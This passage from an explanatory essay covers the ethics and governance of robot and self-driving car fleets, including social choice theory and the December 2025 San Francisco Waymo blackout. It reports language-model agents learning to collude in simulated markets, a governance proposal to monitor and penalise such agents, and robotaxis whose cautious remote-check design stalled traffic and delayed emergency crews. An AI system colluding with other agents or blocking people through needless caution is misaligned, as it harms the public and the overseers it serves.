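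Krügel and Uhl compare this to a rescue from a burning building, which more people will attempt if they have a chance of surviving. Nobody in the study was in danger, so Krügel and Uhl propose repeating it with participants who lose money whenever "their" car crashes. Even so, the study suggests that users and regulators may disagree less about everyday driving than about rare crashes in which somebody must die.

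Surveys of individual choices also can't settle which point of view a designer should take. The Moral Machine, a website run by MIT, collected answers to crash dilemmas from people around the world between 2016 and 2020. Thoma objects that it asked what one car should do in one crash, as if the car were simply replacing a driver. A manufacturer decides what many cars will do in many crashes, and people asked about that might answer differently.

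### One setting for every car, or a choice for each user

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that all cars should have the same mandatory ethics setting. As Thoma summarises their case, people who could choose might each pick a selfish setting, even though they would all prefer that everyone had a more altruistic one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like that of the two robots that both save their charge.

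Some simple numbers bring out the structure. In a population of a million, suppose that 100 cars a year must kill either their one passenger or five pedestrians, and that everyone is equally likely to be in any of these positions. The table gives one person's yearly risk of death, in chances per million:

| | Others' cars minimise deaths | Others' cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| This person's car minimises deaths | 100 | 600 |
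| This person's car protects its passenger | 0 | 500 |

A protective car lowers its owner's risk by 100, whatever the others choose. But if everybody chooses one, everybody's risk is 500, when it could have been 100. A mandatory setting gives everybody the lower risk, so everyone has a selfish reason to vote for it.

That reason doesn't apply to anyone who is never on foot, because such a person is safest when every car protects its passengers. Somebody who never rides in a car has the opposite interest, and has no say if the buyers choose. The mandatory setting still cuts total deaths from 500 to 100, but its defenders can't claim it is in everyone's interest unless people's risks are fairly similar.

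*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) explores a control that lets passengers choose how a self-driving car weighs lives. An altruistic setting prefers other people, an egoistic one prefers the passengers, and an impartial one counts everyone equally. Passengers could change the setting for a particular journey, such as one with a child in the car. If only people outside the car are in danger, the setting makes no difference, and the car minimises deaths.

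A more precise version lets the passenger choose any weight x between 0 and 1 for their own life, which leaves 1 − x for somebody else's. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and picks the smaller result. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5, and going straight would kill a pedestrian with probability 0.9. The car compares

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36,

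and swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, going straight would score 0.28, and the car would hit the pedestrian. An impartial car would swerve in both cases.

Contissa and colleagues argue for the knob partly on legal grounds. Courts may excuse drivers who save their own lives by sacrificing others, under the defence of necessity. A programmer who makes the same choice is in no danger, so the defence may not apply. The knob lets the passenger, whose life is at stake, make the choice instead. The passenger might still have to pay compensation, and insurers would presumably charge more for the egoistic setting.

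It is doubtful whether the defence would cover a passenger who set the knob a month earlier. The defence exists for people who face a present danger, and this passenger had plenty of time to think about the pedestrians. Contissa and colleagues reply that the passenger anticipated the danger when choosing the setting. But anticipating a danger also makes the choice more deliberate, and courts in different countries might weigh these two points differently.

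Thoma offers a more general reason to let users choose. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, and perhaps governments and companies should not impose one answer. Some defenders of personal settings go further and call a mandatory setting paternalistic. Thoma points out that this assumes the decision belonged to the user. That assumption is plausible when the risk falls on the user alone, but much less so when it falls on a pedestrian, who didn't choose the setting and can't see it. One expert interviewed for *All things equal*, a study of people who work on autonomous vehicles, thought that cars should protect their occupants because human drivers would protect themselves. Even if drivers would, that gives the pedestrian no reason to accept a car that does the same.

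A regulator could compromise by letting users turn the knob only from impartial towards altruistic. Users could then take on extra risk but not pass it to others. The surveys suggest such a car might sell badly, although Krügel and Uhl's participants might have been content with it.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory. This avoids writing down whose life counts for more. But a car without a setting still has to position itself on the road, and Krügel and Uhl point out that every position distributes risk. They describe patents in which Google and later Waymo set out how a car could multiply the size of each risk, including risks to pedestrians, by its probability and add up the results. Somebody has to choose those sizes, even if they are not called ethics settings.

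Thoma sees drawbacks to both answers to the moral proxy problem. If cars are as cautious as their users would be, more people will almost certainly die overall. If they follow the designer's calculation, users will have to accept choices they would never have made, and companies or governments will gain control over decisions that individuals used to make. It would also be unfair to blame a user for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of cars. Thoma therefore doubts that designers and users can simply share the responsibility.

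### Whether a total can justify one person's loss

The company with 10,000 deliveries can ignore its failures because it also collects the gains. If 10,000 different people each own one robot, about 9,000 of them gain 10 and about 1,000 lose 60. The total is still 30,000, but no single owner receives it. The philosopher John Rawls objected to utilitarianism because it treats gains to some people as if they made up for losses to others, the way one person's later gains can make up for an earlier loss.

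When money can repair the losses, the owners can solve the problem by insuring one another. If each successful owner pays 7 into a fund, it collects 63,000, enough to give each of the 1,000 others 63, and everybody ends with 3. Even the cautious owner should accept the trip on these terms, so the high-level and low-level points of view can agree. But the fund has to exist, so a company that keeps the gains and leaves the losses with the owners can't use it to justify the trip. Insurance also doesn't work when all the robots fail together, because nobody is left to pay.

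A compensation fund cannot make up for a passenger's death. Contissa and colleagues cite Filippo Santoni de Sio's argument that cars should not follow a utilitarian program, because the law does not generally allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others. This is a serious objection to a car that steers its passenger into a wall. It is a weaker objection to a small change in lane position, since a rule against imposing any risk of death would forbid driving. The argument also does not support an egoistic car, because the pedestrians it would hit are innocent too.

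Krügel and Uhl mention a view between these positions, that people may impose a risk only on those who have agreed to it. They suggest that a representative survey or a popular vote might substitute for that agreement. But a majority can vote for a rule that puts most of the risk on a minority, such as cyclists, so a vote alone doesn't resolve Rawls's objection.

The objection applies to owners, passengers and pedestrians, and it may seem to apply to robots as well. A fleet sacrifices one robot for the total when it lets that robot run out of battery so that the others can finish their work. Whether this can wrong the robot depends on whether it has interests, that is, whether anything can be good or bad for the robot itself.

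A bioethicist writing in the magazine Undark (2026) summarises the dispute. Some people argue that if an entity behaves like those we already care about morally, we may owe it consideration too. Others reply that this mistakes engineered behaviour for moral standing and makes it easier for the humans in charge to escape responsibility.

The first argument is weak for a delivery robot, because a programmer can make it plead for its charger or let its battery run out silently without changing anything else about it. Behaviour that is so easy to add or remove is poor evidence of an interest. This doesn't prove that no machine could have interests, and some people would want to be cautious about more complex ones, but a fixed 25% threshold gives no reason for such caution.

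### Drones that share a corridor

Companies do have interests, at least in the sense that their owners and customers gain or lose. A plan that is best for a group of robots can repeatedly burden one company. Suppose two operators fly drones through a narrow corridor that fits one drone at a time. Operator A has four light drones that each need one minute to cross, and Operator B has one heavy drone that needs four minutes. All five are ready at once, and a traffic program chooses the order.

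| Order | A's average wait | B's wait | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| B last | 1.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| B fourth | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 13 minutes |
| B first | 5.5 minutes | 0 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Random order, on average | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 16 minutes |

The program minimises the total waiting time by sending B last, so if the same drones meet every hour, B goes last every time. Each place that B moves forward shortens its wait by one minute and delays one of A's drones by four. Putting B fourth makes the waits nearly equal but adds 30% to the total.

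The last row shows the results of a first-come, first-served rule if drones request the corridor in no particular order. The rule isn't designed to favour either operator, but in practice it would help whichever can file its flights earlier. A company with regular parcel deliveries could book the corridor days ahead, while one that carries urgent medicine could not.

How much efficiency a fairer plan loses depends on the situation. In Kim and Sycara's simulated games, more equal earnings barely lowered the total in Cleanup but lowered it more in Coins. Friedrich and colleagues improved total welfare over first come, first served, but because that is a sum, we can't tell from it whether one operator was made worse off to shorten the others' trips.

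Payments could help. Going first instead of last would save B four minutes but delay A's drones by a total of 16 minutes, so A could pay B to wait and still be better off. However, VCG payments would not compensate B, and passing the money on to B could bring back the incentive to lie.

The operators could also take turns, which would put B no later than second. But A could then register its four drones under four companies and claim four turns for each of B's. Turns would be fair only if somebody decided what counts as one operator and both companies accepted the decision.

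## Who has the authority to define correct collective behaviour

If Operator A also ran the corridor's traffic program, it could give itself the extra turns without B's agreement and refuse a slot to any drone that jumped the queue. This would give it power, the ability to make others do something. A might also have expertise, since it would see every flight and know the delays better than anyone. But authority is the right to decide what others must do, and A would still have to show that it had this right.

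A consultant who calculates waiting times may have expertise but no power, and a court may have the right to decide the dispute but know little about drones. The structure of a fleet's software determines only who prevails. Frasheri and colleagues distinguish hierarchical groups, in which robots must obey those ranked above them, from distributed groups, in which all have equal weight in a decision, but either kind of group could carry out a rule that nobody had the right to make.

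### Six claimants

Visitors, porters pushing beds, and robots from three owners share the hospital lift. Somebody has to write the specification that sets the order in which they use it, and six parties have some claim to write it.

The designer has to make some decisions before anyone else can. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) points out that even a designer who wants the public to choose must first pick whom to ask and how to count the answers. (This is not the Baum who wrote about the care robot.) Designers also know what the robots can do. But deciding first doesn't give anyone the right to decide, and knowing how a lift controller works doesn't help anyone judge whether a patient on a trolley should wait for a blood sample. The argument from design doesn't establish a right to decide either.

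Owners and operators have a claim to define correct behaviour because they paid for the robots and will have to answer for any damage. In a locked warehouse at night, that claim is nearly sufficient, because nobody else has much at stake. It is weaker in a hospital. A cleaning contractor may decide which floors its robots clean first, but owning them doesn't entitle it to decide how long a patient waits for the lift.

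Users know what they need, and some decisions are theirs alone. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants their phone to block such images. Putting that choice to a vote among all phone users would violate the person's autonomy. The economist Amartya Sen formalised this point in 1970 as a condition he called liberalism, which leaves certain choices to the individual. But robots in a shared space make few choices that affect only one user. When a nurse calls the lift for one robot, for example, nobody else can use it until that robot is done.

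Patients, porters and visitors have to live with the results, and people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Seth Baum calls this the procedural justification for consulting society. But it covers a great many people. A car's energy use, for example, slightly affects everyone on Earth. If everyone affected had an equal vote, visitors who would rather not wait an extra minute could outvote the few patients whose treatment depends on the samples.

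A public authority can bind all these parties, including competing owners who would not accept one another's rules. In a democracy, the people it binds can also vote its leaders out. But its rules may still be unjust or badly informed, and several public bodies may claim authority over the same decision, as they have with robotaxis in California.

Finally, the robots might work out rules among themselves. They meet thousands of times in situations no designer foresaw, so they could discover which rules work. But rules that work for the robots may be bad for everyone else. For example, two fleets could agree to hold the lift for each other but never for a porter.

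### When a robot should defer to a coordinator

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Under this test, a directive binds someone if they are likely to act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgment. A delivery robot has no moral reasons of its own, so the test has to use the reasons of the people the robot acts for.

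Suppose a supplier's pharmacy robot can take either of two lifts. Using its own sensors, it picks the faster one 70% of the time. The hospital's coordinator, a program that receives every robot's position and the queue at each lift, picks the faster one 90% of the time. The supplier wants its medicines to arrive quickly, so the robot serves the supplier better by obeying the coordinator.

It also has to obey when it disagrees. A robot that followed the coordinator only when the two agreed would always do what it had already planned, and would be right 70% of the time. Raz concludes that a binding directive replaces the reasons it depends on, instead of being one more reason to weigh against them. A robot that did weigh the two estimates would reach the same result here. If their errors are independent, the coordinator is right in 79% of disagreements:

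(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79.

The coordinator has authority only where it has better information than the robot. If the robot's camera shows a person lying in front of the second lift, and the coordinator has no camera there, the robot should stop, regardless of the schedule.

Suppose the coordinator orders the pharmacy robot to give way to the cleaning robots because it ranks clean floors above prompt medicines. Its data on lift queues don't make it a better judge of that ranking. Anyone can check afterwards which lift was faster, and so whose predictions to trust, but no similar record shows who is good at ranking floors against medicines. People who disagree about the ranking will also disagree about who judges such things well. The test therefore supports deference on facts and schedules much more readily than on the choice of goals.

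It doesn't entirely rule out deferring to others about ends. A hospital ethics committee that hears from patients may well judge better than a supplier with a contract to fulfil. If all the owners' robots are saving their battery charge, but every owner would gain if all of them served, each owner does better under a common binding rule, even if the rule-maker has no special knowledge. Raz later added a second condition, that getting the matter right should be more important than deciding it for oneself. A patient's decision about a risky treatment could fail that condition, however wise the adviser.

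One objection is that the test makes authority too easy to get. A rival supplier with an excellent scheduling program might pass it even though nobody asked that supplier to take charge. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz has argued that Raz's account leaves too little room for the procedures a democratic government uses to reach its decisions.

The philosopher Seth Lazar asks for more in *Governing the Algorithmic City*. He argues that people who hold power over others have to justify what they use it for, how they use it, and why they should be the ones to hold it. Raz's test deals mainly with the first requirement. A lift coordinator that halves the number of late samples, follows a published rule and lets staff appeal meets the first two. If the cleaning contractor runs it and can change the rule without asking, it fails the third, and faster samples don't make up for that. Meeting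 all three would be a lot to ask of a program that only chooses between two lifts, but it seems reasonable once the program decides which patients wait.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Suppose the hospital asks people what its fleet should aim for. Seth Baum identifies three questions it has to answer before it can use their replies.

Standing is the question of whose views count. Letting the occupants of a self-driving car choose its speed gives standing only to them. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of autonomous vehicles varied by 13% depending on their programming, a large amount across a global fleet. Children are a harder case. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and elections exclude them, though their parents may speak for them. Future generations can't answer a survey, and neither can next year's hospital patients, who have an interest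 in how quickly the robots wear out their batteries today.

The second question is how to measure each person's views. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while a car that asks her how she ought to drive will go slowly and save energy. Either car could be said to follow her real values. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, in which estimates of the yearly discount rate ranged from −6%, at which later gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains count for nothing. Much of the variation seems to come from how researchers measured the rate.

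In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) prefer to observe what people do rather than ask them about hypothetical dilemmas, because the answers don't reliably predict behaviour. But behaviour can also be misleading. If nurses in a hospital mark every request as urgent to get a robot sooner, a program trained on their requests will learn to treat them all as urgent.

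The third question, aggregation, is how to combine the views. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it, so the people who wrote most often had the most influence, and they taught it to be obscene. A hospital robot that learned its priorities from incoming calls would favour the ward that called most. Giving each person one vote would fix this but could let a majority ignore a small ward with very sick patients. Giving each department one vote would protect the small ward, but dividing a large department into four would then give it four votes.

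Baum and Slavkovik doubt that votes should always be equal. They suggest that even in a shared system, some people might have a veto because of their role, as a doctor might when software ranks patients for treatment. Somebody would then have to decide which roles carry a veto.

The hospital can't leave these three questions to the consultation itself. A vote could change who is entitled to vote, but that vote would need an initial list of voters. Baum's example is that women in the United States and other countries first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that asking society only moves the moral choices somewhere less visible.

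Baum goes further and suggests that a designer might as well choose a moral view directly, since defending that choice may be no harder than defending the three answers. This underrates how much control the designer would gain by deciding the result outright instead of only influencing it through the choice of voters. Baum accepts that consulting people reduces how far designers impose their own views, and that reduction matters to a patient who disagrees with the designer.

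Somebody may also try to manipulate the people a designer consults. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) warns that somebody could try to influence an AI system by changing the societal values it follows. For example, a supplier might campaign among nurses for a priority rule that favours its robots. Campaigns are a normal part of politics, however, and according to a summary by GCRI, Baum's research institute, people need ethics to tell good manipulation from bad. They can't get that standard just by asking society again, because somebody may have manipulated the answer.

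### What Arrow and Harsanyi rule out

Even with the voters chosen and their views known, combining them can fail. Suppose three groups of staff rank three objectives for the fleet:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | Short waits | Low energy use | Few encounters with people |
| Managers | Low energy use | Few encounters with people | Short waits |
| Porters | Few encounters with people | Short waits | Low energy use |

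With one vote per group, short waits beat low energy use by two to one, low energy use beats few encounters, and few encounters beat short waits. Baum uses this pattern, known as Condorcet's paradox, to show that a group may have no consistent ranking even when each member does. The pattern also gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. A chair who wants short waits to win can first hold the vote between the other two, which low energy use wins before losing to short waits. With a different order, the chair can make either of the others win.

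The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that better voting rules can't remove every problem of this kind. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, but at least two, no rule can do all of the following:

- accept any set of rankings from the voters
- always produce a complete and consistent group ranking
- rank one option above another whenever every voter does
- rank any two options only by how the voters rank those two
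- avoid a dictator, meaning one voter whose preferences between options always become the group's

A rule that breaks the fourth condition gives influence to whoever writes the ballot. Suppose a rule gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Three wards rank objective A first, B second and C last, and two wards rank B first, C second and A last. B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. Without C on the ballot, A would have beaten B by three wards to two.

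Arrow's theorem therefore rules out a program that could take any rankings from the hospital's staff and patients and always return a consistent ranking that meets the other conditions. A majority vote still works when there are only two options, or when the options lie on a scale and everybody prefers values closer to their own favourite. For example, if five people want the robots to recharge at 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 40%, then 20% beats every other threshold by a majority. Another way to avoid the problem is to ask how strongly people prefer one option to another, which Arrow's rules cannot take into account.

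John Harsanyi, another economist, showed in 1955 where the third way leads. His theorem assumes that each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, that the system's ranking has the same form, and that everyone uses the same probabilities. It also assumes that the system is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. The system objective must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, apart from a constant:

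G = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + … + w_nu_n.

Anyone who accepts these conditions can't also adopt the objective of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, or value a fair chance for its own sake. Suppose two equally ill patients need the same robot, and each has a utility of 1 if it comes and 0 if it doesn't. With equal weights, always sending it to the first patient gives 1 + 0 = 1 and tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the objective ranks them equally, although most people would think the coin toss fairer. Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967, and it is a good reason to doubt that a system's ranking has to follow expected utility. The theorem also doesn't cover the risk-averse owner who turned down the 90% delivery, because that owner doesn't rank gambles by expected utility.

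The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. A person's preferences stay the same whether we write their utilities on a scale from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100, so preferences alone don't determine how much one patient's gain counts against another's. The lift queue used money as the common scale, which favoured owners who could afford to report higher costs. Replacing money with a better scale requires someone with the authority to compare people's gains.

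### Choosing without knowing one's place

One way to make such comparisons fairly is to imagine choosing a rule without knowing whom it will favour. Harsanyi and Rawls both used this idea, which Rawls called the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi thought that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the rule with the highest average utility, while Rawls thought that people behind the veil would choose the rule under which the worst-off person does best.

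*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of which principle people choose for an AI assistant. The studies had 2,508 participants in total, and two were preregistered. In the main game, each participant gathered wood alongside three computer-controlled players, in fields with many trees or few. Participants chose whether the assistant would raise the group's total harvest, mostly by working in the dense fields, or help the players with the poorest fields. Some participants knew which position they would have, and others had to choose before finding out. The choices affected their pay.

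Suppose the assistant could add eight units of wood in the best field or four in the worst. Someone with a one-in-four chance of getting each field would gain two units on average if the assistant helped the best field and one if it helped the worst. Harsanyi's rational chooser would choose help for the best field if wood were all that mattered. Participants behind the veil were consistently more likely than the others to choose help for the worst-off. Their attitudes to risk and their politics did not adequately explain this, and they mentioned fairness more often in their reasons. They were also more likely to keep their choice in a later round, when they knew their position and could gain by switching.

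The result is good evidence that the veil changes what people choose, at least when the stakes are small. It is weaker as a mandate for a hospital, because the researchers had already answered Baum's questions by deciding who took part, offering only two principles, and using programs whose welfare didn't matter as the other three players.

Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, reports on software agents designed to follow Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off. In simulated berry harvesting, groups of these agents had fairer results and higher total welfare than groups without the principle. Woodgate warns that designing a system around one moral doctrine may impose it on people who reject it. The simulation results don't resolve that objection, so a designer who took the two studies together as grounds for building the principle into a fleet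 would still have to address it.

### Leaving the decision to institutions

If no single party has the right to decide everything, the parties could set up an institution in which each has a role. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, propose judging robots by the norms of the sociotechnical system they belong to, which includes people and organisations as well as machines. The norms define what each party must, may or may not do. In one example, a car manufacturer promises a regulator to install a device that disables any car driven for more than an hour without a safety certificate. The owner may override the device by declaring an emergency.

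Chopra and Singh distinguish regulation, which leaves a robot able to break a norm, from regimentation, which builds the norm into the machinery. Under regimentation, a lift might not open for a cleaning robot while a bed is waiting. This prevents queue-jumping, but it also keeps the robot out when it has a good reason to go first. Regulation allows for such cases and relies on people to account for what they did. In Chopra and Singh's example, a nurse who gives a dying patient a controlled drug without a prescription owes an explanation, and may deserve praise once he has given it.

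Stakeholders revise the norms when the outcomes don't match their values. For example, a manufacturer might listen to passengers' conversations to choose advertisements for them. Even if this broke no norm, the passengers would have reason to ask for a new one. Chopra and Singh's proposal is therefore more than a defence of existing rules, although they call a system's norms its "objective ethics".

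It is less clear who decides that a mismatch exists. By their definition, a system is ethical at a given time, from the point of view of a set of values, if its outcomes match those values at that time. The values can be the system's own or another system's, so two systems can each be unethical by the other's values, and the definition gives no way to choose between the two judgments. Chopra and Singh want designers to make sure they involve every potential stakeholder, but someone still has to decide who the stakeholders are.

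Murukannaiah and colleagues define a stakeholder as anyone with an interest in how the system works, whether or not they make decisions in it. When a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and the physician make decisions and the patient generally doesn't, but all three would take part in negotiating the specification. Each offer would be a complete specification, which the others could accept, reject or counter with another.

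This proposal would give patients a say over the rules without requiring them to direct the robots themselves. However, it is a research agenda that has not been tested in trials, and negotiations favour parties that can walk away. A supplier can move its robots to another hospital more easily than a patient with a broken hip can leave. Whoever sets the rules of the negotiation would also have to decide what happens when the parties fail to agree, and a party that likes the current arrangement will want it to continue in that case.

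### Rules that agents make themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations, and identified eight principles behind their success. For example, there are clear limits on who may take what, users help to change the rules that affect them, and penalties start small. In *Axiomatization of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organizing Institutions* (2012), Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis turned six of the eight into formal rules for software agents that share a resource. In their simulations, groups that followed more of the principles were better at keeping their members and preserving the resource.

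Robots that share a charger could use such rules. They might agree that each leaves at 60% charge and that a robot that overstays loses its next turn, then vote to change the 60% if queues grow. This would suit a building with several owners and no central planner. But the patients who depend on the robots aren't members of the group, and a rule can last because it benefits the members at the patients' expense. The robots also wouldn't have chosen their voting procedure, since a programmer would have written it. Another of Ostrom's principles is that outside authorities accept the group's right to make its own rules, so the robots would still need those authorities' consent to govern themselves.

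Nallur and Collier, in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, would give agents more freedom. Their agents would play tournaments of different games, such as 100 rounds of a game that rewards being in the minority, followed by 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent could simulate the consequences of its actions, recognise others from one game to the next, and propose rules of behaviour for the others to accept or reject. Successful agents would reproduce, and a code of conduct that most agents still followed at the end of a tournament would count as the ethics of their society.

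The argument for this is that human morality also seems to have grown out of repeated dealings between people, and it varies with a society's circumstances. A designer who fixes the rules in advance also can't foresee every situation. But Nallur and Collier report no results, and they assume that agents never break a code they have agreed to. That assumption removes one of the hardest parts of the problem, because a robot can gain by breaking its promise, as in the serve-or-save game. They also expect an agent's bargaining strength to affect the outcome, so the code would partly reflect which agents have more power.

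The most serious objection, which they raise themselves, is that the agents may settle on a stable code that people find unacceptable. They propose that people specify in advance which kinds of rule the agents may not form. People would also choose the games and the measure of success. If so, most of the authority claimed for the robots would belong to the designer, who decides what they may agree on. Agreement among robots could still help find workable rules, which people with the authority to do so could then adopt or refuse.

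*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) places less trust in the agents. It starts from evidence that agents that behave well alone can learn to collude, as when language models in simulated markets divide products among themselves instead of competing. It proposes a "governance graph" that defines who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Monitoring and penalising the agents while they run would then make following the rules their best choice.

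In the serve-or-save game, saving earns one point more than serving, so a two-point penalty for saving makes serving the better choice. The penalty works whatever objectives the robots have learned, provided that points affect their choices and they can't hide what they do. It would work just as well for a bad rule, since a penalty for serving porters would produce a fleet that ignored porters. Pierucci and colleagues want the agents to behave according to the preferences of the "human modellers", so they take for granted that the modellers have the right to write the graph. In Lazar's terms, the graph may explain how the modellers' power works, but it doesn't justify their holding it.

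### Rules for changing the rules

Each of these institutions also needs rules about who may change its rules and how. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, formalises these. Rule-makers face two kinds of limit. Higher-level rules restrict what a new rule should contain, as a human rights charter does for national laws. Procedural rules determine what counts as making a rule at all, such as a vote in parliament to change the law. The hospital's procedure, for example, might require the medical director to approve changes. If the cleaning manager instead emails the robots' programmer to demand priority in the lift, the robots may well get it, but the email is not a valid rule change.

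King's software checks lower-level rules against higher ones. One case study covers the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, its Data Retention Directive and a set of regulations under it. When a rule fails the check, the software searches for the smallest change that would make it comply while staying as close as possible to what the rule-makers intended. A hospital could use a similar method to check whether a new lift rule for robots conflicts with its fire regulations.

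Such a check takes the higher rules as given, but somebody made those rules too. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the series of rules ends in a practice in which officials accept certain ways of making law as valid and hold one another to them. This explains how a legal system can work without endless higher rules, but it doesn't show that the system is just. For example, under accepted procedures, only men could vote until they extended the vote to women.

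A porter who objects to the lift rule can complain to the hospital's management, then to the health regulator, and finally to an elected legislature. If the robots had agreed on the rule among themselves, the porter would first have to find someone with the right to change it.

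## Robotaxis and emergency services in California: a dispute over authority

San Francisco firefighters have faced much the same problem as the porter, but with a stalled robotaxi blocking their way instead of a delivery robot. They can complain to the company that runs the cars, the city, two state agencies or a federal one. Each has claimed some right to say how a fleet of driverless cars should behave, and they disagreed much more sharply after a power cut in December 2025.

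### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the outage began just after 1 pm, peaked about two hours later and affected some 130,000 customers of Pacific Gas and Electric, the local utility. Many traffic signals went dark. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, had about 1,000 cars in the city.

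Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its account of the outage, the company explains that a car may also request a "confirmation check" before it crosses. The car stays where it is until a remote assistant responds. The assistant advises the car but does not steer it.

For the first few hours, this worked. Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, that requests rose well above the usual level at about 5 pm. Answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or recall them to the depot. It had already started recalling some at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power.

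Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had disrupted the mobile phone network and cut the cars off from the remote staff. The delay of several hours fits either that explanation or Waymo's, since phone masts often have backup batteries. Waymo has the logs, and its explanation is plausible, but no outside body seems to have checked it.

### How a cautious check blocked the streets

For one car, asking remote staff for help is sensible. A 20-second wait barely inconveniences its passenger, while a wrong guess at a dark junction could cause a serious crash. But all the cars share the same staff, so even a small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose, as an invented example, that the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, the cars rarely wait long. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute, so after 40 minutes 200 cars are waiting and the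 next car to ask waits ten minutes. A quarter more staff or a fifth fewer requests would have prevented the queue.

Once there is a queue, each new request also delays every later one, by three seconds in this example. If 500 more requests arrive before the queue clears, one car's check delays the others by a total of 25 minutes. Like the robot choosing the narrow aisle in the warehouse, the car does not factor in that delay. The cars also wait in the road, so they hold up buses and fire engines as well as each other.

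Waymo writes that it introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote assistants for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That may be enough when cars need help at different times and places, but in a blackout hundreds of them need help with the same problem in the same hour.

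Waymo ran all these cars, so it could change the rule without negotiating with anyone. It has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that the cars there send requests less often. The cars will therefore cross some dark junctions without the human check that Waymo once thought worthwhile. Waymo alone decided how much of that caution to give up for clearer streets.

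### What the figure of 1,500 counts

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars entered the area affected by the blackout between noon and 11 pm, and there were 1,593 "stoppage events". The commission defines these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car can't proceed without outside help. If all 829 cars stopped, each did so about twice on average. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, states that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled" during the blackout, and KQED also writes of more than 1,500 robotaxis. These counts can't be right, because they exceed the number of cars that entered the area.

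Even as a count of stops, the figure is a poor measure of the disruption. Waymo points out that it includes stops for other reasons, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. But it also leaves out stops of less than two minutes and counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. The cars stood still for a total of 53 hours if every stop lasted two minutes, or 265 hours if the average was ten. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave no durations in its answer.

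Waymo was reluctant to release even the number of stops, claiming in January that it was confidential. The Voice of San Francisco, citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reports that a judge reprimanded the company for withholding the number. Waymo then disclosed it voluntarily.

Waymo prefers to cite the more than 7,000 dark traffic signals its cars crossed that day. That figure and the number of stops can both be correct, because a car that blocked a junction for ten minutes and then crossed it could appear in both. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The city's count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve matches the remaining 4%. Waymo adds that some of these cars had parked out of the flow of traffic.

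A few cars did the most serious harm. According to SFCTA, at least three directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders (police, firefighters and ambulance crews) 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. A fleet could make half as many stops and still cause this much harm if those stops were on streets that emergency crews needed.

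### Flat batteries on 4 July 2026

Six months later, on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge again left Waymos stuck, stranding dozens in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing, as ABC7 San Francisco reported in *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). One driver had been in the jam for two hours, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*.

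SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of robotaxis that waited behind a disabled Waymo at a junction instead of driving round it. People in the cars behind them were slow to realise that the robotaxis were not going to move. Waiting behind a stationary car is usually right, because it will usually move soon, but when several cars in a row wait behind one that can't move, they form a barrier.

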